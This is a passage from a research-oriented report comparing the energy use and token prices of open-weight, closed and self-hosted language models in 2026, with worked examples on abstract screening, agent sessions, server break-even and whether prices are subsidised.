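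The benefit of reasoning depends heavily on who made the model. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, and the GLM models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained 12.0. Qwen models lost a median of 0.7 points, and 8 of the 14 Qwen pairs scored lower with reasoning on. Models that already scored well without reasoning tended to gain least.

Some of those losses come from the limit on answer length. Each test allowed between 4,000 and 32,000 output tokens, and answers that hit the limit before reaching a conclusion counted as wrong. Turning reasoning on raised the average share of answers that hit the limit from 3% to 17%. Yang and Armour then raised the limit for four models, up to 128,000 tokens. Going beyond 32,000 tokens added 7 to 25 points on a competition mathematics test and used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. In the final doubling of the limit, each extra point took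 1 Wh for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh for GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of the four at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit. Comparisons of reasoning models are hard to interpret unless they state the limit.

Other published multipliers are much larger. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that the AI Energy Score project, led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, tested 40 open models and found that reasoning took 30 times as much energy on average. An earlier version of the story (Bloomberg, 2025) put the figure at 100. One small DeepSeek model used 50 Wh per 1,000 prompts without reasoning and 7,626 Wh with it. Chung and colleagues give a multiplier of 25, but they compare difficult science problems with reasoning on to ordinary chat with it off, so part of the gap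 comes from the task.

Most of the disagreement comes from how long the answers are without reasoning. A thousand tokens of reasoning multiply the output many times over if a model would otherwise reply in a sentence, but add proportionally less if it already writes out its working, as the models in Yang and Armour's tests probably did. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) gave the same 15 mixed prompts to small models on a consumer graphics card. Reasoning multiplied the energy per prompt by 1.7 for a small Gemma 4 model and by 7 for the smallest Qwen 3.5, while the energy per token hardly changed. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* reports a Microsoft estimate in which energy also rises with the length of the answer, from 0.31 Wh for 300 tokens to 3.91 Wh for 5,000.

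For research work, this means that reasoning mode is proportionally most expensive on short-answer jobs such as labelling and screening.

Some models also offer intermediate settings, which don't always save much energy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 8,504 Wh for the AI Energy Score's 1,000 prompts on its high setting and still used 5,313 Wh on low.

### Energy ratings and specialised models

The AI Energy Score rates models' energy use on ten common tasks, including text generation, classification, summarising and speech recognition. For each task, the project runs 1,000 queries ten times on an H100 card, one query at a time, and measures the card's energy use. It divides the range of results into five equal bands and awards one to five stars. Because the bands move when new models are added, a model can lose stars without using more energy. The rating doesn't include the quality of a model's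 output.

Specialised models can use far less energy than models that generate text. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, small text classifiers based on DistilBERT, which sort texts into categories but can't write, use 0.22 Wh per 1,000 texts. Text-generating models that fit on one consumer graphics card use 1.3 to 82 Wh per 1,000 queries.

At the DistilBERT rate, screening 20,000 abstracts would take about 4 Wh. The actual figure would be higher, because abstracts are longer than the leaderboard's texts, which average only about 160 tokens, and the rest of the machine also uses energy. Even at 30 Wh, the job would use less than a hundredth of the 4.8 kWh estimated for a model at a large cloud company. However, a team first has to train the classifier on abstracts that people have labelled for that review. A team that screens a few hundred by hand to check a language model will already have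 some of those labels, though perhaps not enough.

A large percentage saving can also be too little energy to matter. OpenAI's largest Whisper speech recognition model uses 87 Wh to transcribe 1,000 short recordings, and the smallest uses 13 Wh. The difference is about half the energy that an average prompt to Hausfather's coding agent used. A sociologist transcribing interviews would save almost no energy by using the smallest model, and would get a worse transcript.

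The other main set of measurements comes from the ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan, where Chung and colleagues tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 cards and the newer B200. Their tests are closer to how a commercial service works than the AI Energy Score because they send many requests at once. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* reports that the energy use of open-weight models varies by a factor of 300 on some tasks. Image input raised the energy per token to between 1.1 and 5.2 times that of text, and video to between 1.3 and 15 times. A historian working with scanned documents will therefore probably use more energy than an estimate based on word count.

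### The "Small is Sufficient" estimate

Moving people to smaller models could cut the energy that AI uses by 27.8% and would have saved 31.9 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, as da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimate. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

One study took the most popular tasks on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and compared the best-scoring model for each task with a much smaller one that scored nearly as well. On average, the smaller models used 65.8% less energy and scored 3.9% lower. The energy saving was largest for mature tasks, such as speech recognition (80.6%), and smaller for mathematical reasoning (36%).

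The worldwide saving of 27.8% is lower because many people already use small models. Da Silva Barros and colleagues modelled a scenario in which only users of larger models switch to the efficient one. Average scores rise by 4%, because some popular large models score worse than newer small ones. If everyone switched to the best-scoring model instead, energy use would rise by 111%.

The 65.8% is a reasonable guide to what a researcher might save on a well-defined task, but the worldwide estimate of 31.9 terawatt-hours is a rough guess. It relies mainly on downloads to measure a model's popularity, with web visits for closed services such as ChatGPT, and a single download may serve a million requests or none. The researchers also couldn't run every model, so they estimated the energy use of many from parameter counts, which Yang and Armour's results show to be unreliable. The text-generation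 models they compared are now several generations old.

### A small model on a desk or a frontier model in a data centre

In *How Can We Minimize the Environmental Impact of Our AI Use?*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) asks whether a small open model on a personal computer or a university server uses less energy than Claude in a data centre. He suspects that the frontier model could use less, and he is probably right about some set-ups.

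The main reason is *batching*. To write a token, a graphics card has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If it is writing 200 answers at once, it can produce the next token of each in the same pass. The card draws somewhat more power but produces far more tokens. Commercial services have enough users to fill large batches, but a researcher alone with a graphics card usually doesn't.

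Yang and Armour compared one request at a time with full load for seven configurations on their server with eight H100s. With one request at a time, the server wrote tokens 11 times more slowly but drew only 1.5 times less power, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5.

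The table converts several measurements to the same unit. Zähl and colleagues used a mid-range gaming card, an RTX 4060 Ti. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model used 0.26 Wh to answer one question about an image on a small low-power Nvidia board, the closest hardware in the table to a laptop. The last row repeats the range of the first three sets of energy factors in the previous section.

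| Model and machine | Requests at once | Wh per 1,000 output tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters, gaming card | 1 | 0.08 | Zähl and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, gaming card | 1 | 0.33 | Zähl and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, gaming card | 1 | 0.69 | Zähl and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, low-power board | 1 | 1.0 | *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* |
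| Mixture with 12 billion active, eight H100s | 1 | 2.7 | Yang and Armour |
| Ordinary 70-billion model, eight H100s | 1 | 9.2 | Yang and Armour |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion, one B200 | up to 512 | 0.04 | Chung and colleagues |
| Closed frontier model, large provider | many | 0.66–1.95 | estimates, overhead included |

Most rows include only the energy used by the graphics cards, but the low-power board's figure covers the whole board, and the frontier estimates include the data centre's overhead. If a desktop computer draws 60 watts apart from its graphics card, that would add about 0.3 Wh per 1,000 tokens to the 7-billion-parameter row, bringing it to about 1 Wh.

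On these figures, a 7-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer saves little or no energy compared with a frontier model writing the same amount of text. Models of 3 billion parameters or fewer probably save energy, if they are good enough for the job. The low-power board used 0.26 Wh for one answer, close to the 0.24 Wh that Google reports for a median Gemini prompt.

A large open-weight model uses energy least efficiently when it runs on a campus server that serves one person at a time. In that setup, the 70-billion-parameter model uses roughly 5 to 14 times as much energy per token as a frontier model is estimated to use, before counting the rest of the server. Most of that disadvantage disappears if a whole department shares the server and keeps a queue of work.

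The lowest-energy option for serious work is usually a small or mid-sized open-weight model on a busy shared machine, on campus or at a hosting company. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, run in full batches, uses about a sixteenth as much card energy per token as the 7-billion-parameter model on the gaming card, despite being over four times as large. With overhead of 1.7, it would use about 0.07 Wh per 1,000 tokens, at most a ninth of the frontier estimates. However, a researcher who rents such a model can't check how full the host's machines are, and an unpopular model may be handling few other requests.

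These comparisons cover only text generation. A GPU processes a prompt's tokens in parallel even when it has only one request, so a single user probably loses much less efficiency during prompt processing. The abstract-screening job has 12 input tokens for every output token, so it should suit a small local model better than the table suggests.

Idle time makes local machines look worse. The gaming card drew 12 to 26 watts with a model loaded and nothing to do. At 20 watts it uses about 0.5 kWh a day, which is enough for the 7-billion model to write 700,000 tokens. A machine that stays on all day for a few questions therefore uses nearly all of its electricity while idle. A clean local grid would offset some of the extra emissions. (The purchase price of a workstation card normally exceeds its electricity bill many times over.)

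The measured saving also depends on which parts of the machine the meter covers. Yang and Armour tested Nvidia's GB10, a chip in a small desktop computer, against the workstation card. The GB10 used 39% less energy when they counted only the graphics part of the chip, but 3% more when they counted the whole package with its memory.

### Lower precision

Developers usually release a model's parameters in a 16-bit number format, BF16. Many also release an 8-bit version, FP8, that needs about half the memory. In 28 matched pairs, Yang and Armour found that FP8 used 27% less energy on average. The median change in score was −0.15 points, within the margin of error. Niu and colleagues found that FP8 saved about 30% of the energy for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

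Both results come from busy machines. Chung and colleagues found that with batches of 8 to 16 requests, FP8 used more energy than BF16 in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With batches of more than 64, FP8 used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. The 8-bit format needs extra conversion steps, and its energy savings outweigh the energy those steps use only when the card has plenty to do.

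A single user may still want a low-precision version, because it can make a model fit on the graphics card. Yang and Armour ran two models too large for their card's memory, keeping the remaining parameters in the computer's main memory. Compared with the trend for models that fit, the runs took 7 to 19 times as long and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token.

### Why closed models are missing from the chart

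Anyone can score a closed model through its API, but outsiders can't measure its energy use. They can't read the power sensors, and they don't know how large the model is, what precision the developer uses or how many requests share each card. Token-based estimates don't replace that measurement. Under Llopis-Garcia's size classes, for example, two closed frontier models get the same energy per token whatever their real efficiency.

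Developers of closed models could measure the models' energy use themselves. The ML.ENERGY software runs on private models and hardware, and the AI Energy Score offers a sealed test package that lets a company submit results without revealing the model. The project's December 2025 tests covered only open models. Until developers of closed models take part, researchers can't use measurements to tell how much energy they save by moving from Claude to Gemma.

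### Settings to change before changing the model

The first three settings work with any model, including rented ones. The others are for people who run their own.

1. Turn reasoning mode off, or down to its lowest level, and check a sample of the results. In Yang and Armour's pairs this cut energy to about a quarter on average, and in the screening example it cuts the estimate to a fifth.
2. Ask for shorter answers. In the screening example, returning only a decision would save up to a fifth of the energy, although the team would lose the record of why the model excluded each paper.
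3. Shorten the input. In Niu and colleagues' tests of a 70-billion-parameter model, lengthening prompts from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token.
4. Collect requests and run them together, then shut the machine down or unload the model.
5. Choose a version that fits in the card's memory, and use FP8 for large batches.
6. Lower the card's power limit. Every card in *The Joule Point* (2026) had a setting below its maximum that minimised the energy per request, at some cost in speed. Below that point energy use rises again, so it takes a few trial runs to find.

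## What the same work costs in money on closed, open and self-hosted models

At the list prices of late 2026, screening the 20,000 abstracts costs about $136 on a frontier model and $1.70 on the cheapest small ones. Some open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, cost more to rent than some newer closed models. Buying a server to run Kimi K3 makes sense only for an institution that would otherwise spend about $23,000 a month renting the model.

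### List prices in late 2026

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from the developers' own pages. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list date from November 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* from September, and Moonshot AI's *Flagship Model Kimi K3 Pricing* from July. Kimi K3 prices were still the same in November.

| Model | Type | Fresh input | Cache read | Output |
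|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | frontier, closed | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | frontier, closed | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | mid-tier, closed | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | mid-tier, closed | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | small, closed | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | small, closed | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | large, open-weight | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
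| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | large, open-weight | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 |

Output costs five times as much as fresh input on every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it costs three times as much. A cache read costs a tenth of the fresh-input price on Haiku, Luna and Kimi K3, a twentieth on Opus, Astra and Sol, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Fable therefore costs twice as much as Opus for fresh input and output, but the same for cache reads.

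When a cache read costs a tenth as much as fresh input, re-reading makes up over half the cost of the 50-round agent run described earlier. On Fable 5.2, the run costs about $2.65, and re-reading makes up only about a fifth of that.

The discount applies only while the cache lasts. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the fresh-input price to cache input for five minutes, or twice the fresh-input price to cache it for an hour. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has built up a history of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher stops for twenty minutes to read its results. A five-minute cache will have expired, so processing and storing the history again costs $1.00, compared with $0.02 to read it from a valid cache.

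Several other terms can change a bill substantially:

- Anthropic charges half price for batch requests, which it answers later, and OpenAI also has a half-price tier. Moonshot charges 60% of the standard price for batches, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*.
- DeepSeek charges double on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. A laboratory in Paris pays the peak price for much of the morning, while one in Boston pays the off-peak price all day.
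- Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt is in the cache. OpenAI has also listed higher prices for long prompts to GPT-6 Luna, at twice the usual rate for input.
- Anthropic adds 10% for keeping the processing in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for processing in a chosen region. Data-protection rules may leave a researcher no choice.
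- Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. If the 50-round agent ran on GPT-6 Luna and made 20 searches, the searches would cost $0.20 and the tokens about $0.05.

### The price cuts of 2026

Most of these prices are only a few months old. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the announcements in order:

- On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 for input and $30 for output, and GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6.
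- On 30 July it cut Luna by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20.
- On 21 August it cut Sol to $4 and $20 as a temporary promotion.
- On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same $10 and $50 as its predecessor, but cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25.
- On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. On the same day Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5.
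- On 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the price of cache reads to $0.10.

Prices kept falling after October. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 for both input and output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The price of Anthropic's smallest model fell the most, from $1 for input and $5 for output with Haiku 4.5 in early October to a tenth of that with Haiku 5.5 by mid-November.

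Woolf attributes the cuts mainly to competition, both between the two companies and with cheap open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 takes less computation to serve than Opus 5. Neither explanation shows whether the new prices cover the providers' costs. Woolf also cites data from the cloud company Vercel, whose customers' total spending had risen even though their average cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level.

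Prices fell much further for the small models than for the frontier models, so the ratio between them grew. In late June the screening job would have cost $170 on Fable 5 and $18 on GPT-5.6 Luna, a ratio of about 9. The ratio is now 80, although the saving in dollars has fallen slightly, from $152 to $134.

Some prices have gone up. DeepSeek used to charge $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output on V4 Pro, but by September the output price had more than doubled off-peak and more than quadrupled at peak hours. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* shows the prices of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon doubling to $4 and $20 on 1 December, when a promotion ended. Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double in price on 1 January 2027. A grant budget should therefore date the prices it uses and shouldn't assume a promotional price will last the whole project.

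### Screening 20,000 abstracts

The table shows the cost of the screening job's 12 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, first without reasoning and then with 1,000 reasoning tokens per abstract.

| Model | Decision and short reason only | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at October prices ($10 and $50) | $170 | $1,170 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $136 | $936 |
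| Claude Opus 5.5 | $68 | $468 |
| Kimi K3 | always reasons | $351 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $34 | $234 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $9.90 | $49.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $1.70 | $11.70 |

Reasoning multiplies the bill by about 7 on every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the factor is 5. A mid-tier model that reasons therefore costs more than a frontier model that doesn't. A team that has left reasoning on by default can often save more by changing that setting than by moving down one tier.

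Reasoning cannot be turned off in Kimi K3. Its lowest reasoning level might use far fewer than 1,000 tokens on an abstract, but a trial run would be needed to measure this.

Whether a model is open doesn't predict its place in the table. The two open-weight models differ sevenfold in cost with reasoning on, and both cost more than the small closed ones. Even DeepSeek's newer and cheaper V4.1 Flash would cost $2.40 without reasoning, $0.70 more than Haiku or Luna. The $2.40 assumes the off-peak price that Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out open-weight models, quotes.

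For a single review, the sums are small beside the salary of whoever checks the results. They matter more when a project repeats the job many times or reads whole papers. If 2,000 abstracts pass the screening, the team has 2,000 papers to read. Anthropic's rule of thumb puts a 500-kilobyte PDF at about 125,000 tokens, which exceeds Haiku 5.5's threshold for higher prices, so the input alone would cost $125 on Haiku and $2,000 on Fable 5.2. The plain text of an 8,000-word paper is only about 10,700 tokens, and sending that instead would cost about $2 on Haiku and $170 on Fable. (The rule of thumb goes by file size, so a PDF full of pictures may come to fewer tokens than it suggests.)

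In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro describes using a model to read about 10,000 candidate papers to find out how often researchers reuse datasets from the DANDI Archive, a neuroscience data repository. In August 2026, one pass over the papers cost a little over $100, or about a cent per paper, on a model as capable as that spring's frontier models. At March prices, a pass with a model that capable would have cost several thousand dollars, and the team could have afforded to cover only a sample of the papers.

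### Agent work

In agent work most of the tokens are cache reads, so the headline price for fresh input is a poor guide. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, uses a typical mix for coding agents, with 20 input tokens for every output token and 95% of the input coming from the cache. Out of every 21 tokens, 19 are cache reads, one is fresh input and one is output, so the average price per million tokens is

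$$p = \frac{19\,c + i + o}{21}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $o$ are the prices of cache reads, fresh input and output. For Claude Opus 5.5 that gives (19 × 0.20 + 4 + 20) / 21, or $1.32.

| Model in early October → current model | October | Current |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | $3.76 | $2.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Claude Fable 5.2 | $3.08 | $2.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.32 | $1.32 |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | $1.13 | $1.13 |
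| GPT-6.1 Sol → GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.66 | $0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.38 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.04 | $0.04 |

(Charges for writing to the cache would add 3% to 4% to the current prices of the closed models.)

Kimi K3 costs 70% more than GPT-6.2 Sol for this mix. It is cheaper than Opus 5.5 only while the share of cache reads stays moderate, because Opus charges more for new text and less for re-reading. At current list prices, the tokens in Hausfather's eight-week log would cost about $2,050 on Fable 5.2, $1,460 on Kimi K3, $1,330 on Opus 5.5 and $670 on GPT-6.2 Sol. Kimi K3 is therefore more expensive than Opus for very long sessions, although its input and output prices are 25% lower.

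A small model may not stay cheap in long sessions. Hausfather's logged calls averaged over 200,000 tokens, so most would probably have exceeded Haiku 5.5's price threshold. That would raise the cost of the logged work on that model from about $50 to as much as $240. Keeping sessions short, or having the agent summarise its history before the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens, would avoid most of the increase.

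The 75% cut in Fable's cache-read price on 1 September lowered the cost of using the model by 18% for Wickham's mix of tokens and by a little under half for Hausfather's. Woolf's estimate of 70% to 75% is too high because cache reads make up nearly all of the tokens but a much smaller part of the bill.

All of these figures are for equal numbers of tokens. Models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task and in how often they fail, so a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per finished task.

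### One open-weight model at 21 prices

A researcher who rents an open-weight model can compare prices between hosts. Wickham lists 21 hosts that sell Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. At the agent mix, their prices range from $0.59 to $1.81 per million tokens, and six of them, including Moonshot and Amazon, charge $1.13. The lowest price is below that of GPT-6.2 Sol.

The cheapest host depends on the work. AkashML charges $1.20 for fresh input, compared with Moonshot's $3, but it gives no discount for cache reads, so it is the most expensive of the 21 hosts for agents. The screening job with reasoning has no cache reads and would cost $308 on AkashML and $351 on Moonshot.

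Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest hosts are spending investors' money to win customers. If so, their prices may not last, but a researcher can move to another host without changing the model. If the price of a closed model rises, the researcher has to either pay more or switch to another model and repeat the testing.

### What it costs to host Kimi K3

Wickham also estimates the cost of running Kimi K3 on one's own server. The recipe Wickham follows requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a suitable server costs about $550,000.

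- Borrowing that sum at 8% over three years costs about $17,000 a month.
- Space in a data centre costs about $3,750 a month, bandwidth $600 and electricity $700.
- Smaller items bring the total to around $23,000 a month.

Wickham uses a figure of about 6,000 tokens per second per chip from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. Eight chips would then process 48,000 tokens a second, or 124 billion in a month. At full load, the cost would be $0.19 per million tokens. At 75% utilisation, which Wickham considers reasonable for a commercial host, it would be $0.25, less than a quarter of the $1.13 that Moonshot and several other hosts charge.

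The estimate is rough. Wickham, who works at the software company Posit, used Claude to find the costs, then checked individual facts, and warns that a deeper mistake could remain. The estimate leaves out staff costs and assumes the smallest workable machine, an eight-chip server, whereas Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The smaller server may well be slower per chip. If it ran at half the assumed speed, the cost at 75% utilisation would rise to $0.49, still less than half the usual rental price.

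For a university or a laboratory the harder problem is keeping the machine busy. The break-even utilisation, at which owning the server costs the same as renting, is

$$u^{*} = \frac{C}{p\,T}$$

where $C$ is the monthly cost, $p$ the rental price per million tokens and $T$ the monthly capacity in millions of tokens. With $C$ = 23,000, $p$ = 1.13 and $T$ = 124,000, $u^{*}$ is about 16%, or 20 billion tokens a month. The break-even point moves a good deal with the alternative.

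| Alternative to owning the server | Price per million tokens | Break-even tokens per month | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.32 | 17 billion | 14% |
| Renting Kimi K3 from Moonshot | $1.13 | 20 billion | 16% |
| Renting GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.66 | 35 billion | 28% |
| Renting Kimi K3 from the cheapest host | $0.59 | 39 billion | 31% |
| Renting DeepSeek V4 Pro off-peak | $0.15 | 158 billion | 127% |

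If DeepSeek V4 Pro is good enough for the work, the server can never pay for itself, since it would have to process more tokens than it can handle.

The number of tokens needed to break even doesn't depend on the speed estimate, which is the least certain part of the calculation. A slower server would still break even at 20 billion tokens, but they would take up more of its capacity. Selling the server after three years for $150,000, as Wickham suggests, would lower the break-even to about 13%. Adding half of a system administrator's time, at an assumed $5,000 a month, would raise it to about 20%.

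### One laboratory or a whole university

A laboratory can make the comparison without the formula by checking its monthly rental bill for Kimi K3 against $23,000, the monthly cost of owning the server. Someone who used agents as heavily as Hausfather did would spend about $790 a month renting the model from Moonshot. Five such people would spend about $4,000, so owning the server would cost them nearly six times as much. Owning the server would break even at 29 such people.

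Ordinary chat would need many more people to cost as much as the server, about 1,800 if each had 20 exchanges about a document every working day. One such exchange on Kimi K3 costs about $0.03, assuming Llopis-Garcia's typical token counts plus 1,000 tokens of reasoning, so each person would spend $13 a month.

A large university could have that many users, but they would tend to work at the same time. If they used the server only during a 40-hour working week, an average utilisation of 16% over the month would mean about 69% during those hours, and some people would have to wait. A shared service therefore needs work that can run at night and at weekends, such as screening and labelling jobs, where nobody is waiting for each answer.

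Before buying a server, a university would also have to plan for breakdowns. A second server as a backup would double the cost and the break-even point. It would probably be cheaper to send requests to a commercial host of the same model whenever the university's server is down or full, but projects whose data may not leave the university couldn't do this.

Renting the chips by the hour is another way to avoid paying for idle time. Wickham puts the price at about $4 per chip per hour, so eight chips cost $768 a day. At full speed they could process about 4 billion tokens in that time, more than Hausfather used in eight weeks. A laboratory with a very large batch of work ready could come close to the $0.19 price, but it would need someone who can set up the model, and it would pay the same hourly rate during setup. A job smaller than about 700 million tokens is cheaper through a host.

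### Smaller models and the price of hardware

A small open-weight model runs on a much cheaper machine, but the models it competes with are also much cheaper. Yang and Armour compared four kinds of Nvidia hardware, using second-hand prices from ten eBay listings. Enough hardware to match the speed of one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost $24,000 to $34,000. Spread over three years without interest, $24,000 is $667 a month. At the agent mix, that sum would buy about 18 billion tokens from Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. That is nearly as many tokens as the $550,000 server must process to break even against renting Kimi K3. For the screening job, $667 would pay for almost 400 runs a month.

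Saving money is therefore a weak reason to buy hardware for a small model. There are better ones:

- Interview transcripts, patient records and unpublished data can stay on the laboratory's own machine.
- The model doesn't change or disappear. Moonshot plans to retire its whole K2 series from its own service by the end of December 2026, but a laboratory that has downloaded the weights can go on using them and can repeat an old analysis exactly.
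- The laboratory can train the model further on its own labelled examples. OpenAI has closed this option, known as fine-tuning, to new users, and existing users will lose their customised models when OpenAI retires the models underneath them.

If the laboratory already owns an idle gaming card, screening the abstracts on it would cost only the electricity, probably well under a dollar, though setting it up would take time.

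Electricity is a small part of the cost in every case. Yang and Armour estimate that running their hardware continuously would use $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year at $0.20 per kWh, so the hardware costs at least as much as 14 years of electricity. They leave out the rest of the computer, cooling and maintenance. Wickham estimates that electricity is about 3% of the monthly cost. The share is even lower for rented models, at least frontier ones. The 4.8 kWh estimated for the screening job would cost about $1 at $0.20 per kWh, compared with a bill of $136.

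Researchers therefore can't rely on prices to find low-energy models. The owner of a graphics card who switches to a model that uses a third of the energy might save a few hundred dollars a year at most. The larger benefit is that an efficient model often finishes sooner, which frees the card for other people's work. A high rental price may reflect a large model, a fashionable one or less competition. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about an eighth as much as Kimi K3 for agent work, but it doesn't necessarily use an eighth of the electricity.

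## Whether token prices are subsidised, and how that affects the choice of model

Investors have put enormous sums into the companies that sell AI models, and many customers suspect that today's prices depend on that money. The suspicion can take three forms, which need different evidence:

- *List prices don't cover serving.* The provider loses money on the tokens it sells through its API.
- *List prices don't cover serving plus training.* The provider earns something on each token, but too little to pay for developing its models.
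- *Subscriptions and free plans cost less than list price.* The user pays a flat fee, or nothing, for tokens that would cost more through the API.

Based on evidence from late 2026, list prices probably cover the cost of running the models. Anthropic's revenue now roughly covers training as well, while OpenAI's 2025 revenue fell far short of that. Flat-rate plans cost heavy users much less than the same usage would at list price, and providers have already withdrawn several of these plans.

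### Whether list prices cover serving

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter it took in $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts compute at 58% of revenue. The $9.86 billion also paid for work other than answering customers, so the compute for serving them cost at most 58% of revenue. On average, then, Anthropic charges more for its tokens than it spends on the compute to serve them.

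That average includes subscriptions, which brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A profit on subscriptions could hide a loss on API sales, but this is unlikely because Anthropic sells subscription tokens below list price. In mid-2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on API sales was above 80% (许, *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*), which would mean that serving takes less than 20 cents of each API dollar. SemiAnalysis also forecast an operating profit of $1 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic reported a loss of $567 million, but that was after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, so the forecast of the underlying business was not far off.

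The prices charged by hosts of open-weight models are a separate check on whether tokens are subsidised. Most hosts of Kimi K3 didn't train it, so their prices only have to cover the cost of serving it, which Wickham roughly estimates at less than a quarter of the usual rental price. Wickham concludes that API prices track the underlying cost reasonably well.

Some writers think token prices are subsidised. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026) claims that AI labs effectively lose money on every complex query. The blog post *AI's Affordability Crisis* (June 2026) reports that estimates of what the platforms spend to earn $1 typically range from $8 to $14. No published accounts show costs near that level. OpenAI's costs in 2025, including training and marketing, were $2.60 for each dollar of revenue.

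The better reason for doubt is that company-wide accounts can't show whether one model loses money. Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens served and the revenue and cost per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They want US regulators to require these figures, just as oil companies must already report production, prices and unit costs.

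A company could hide a loss most easily on its small closed models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, and Woolf notes that without the cut Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task. OpenAI therefore had a motive to sell Luna at a loss, though there is no evidence that it did. A researcher who moves from a frontier model to a small closed one may therefore get a more heavily subsidised price.

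The cost of a token also depends on how busy the provider's chips are. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline because it contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays whether or not customers use it. An extra request at a quiet hour therefore costs the company little more than the electricity. Selling batch requests at half price can be worthwhile even if charging everyone that price would lose money.

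### Whether list prices cover training as well

The table compares revenue with all operating costs, which include training, salaries and marketing.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | $2.60 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.35 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $0.92 |
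| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $1.03 |

OpenAI has not published its accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited 2025 figures, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's quarterly figures come from its filing, though no auditor has checked them yet.

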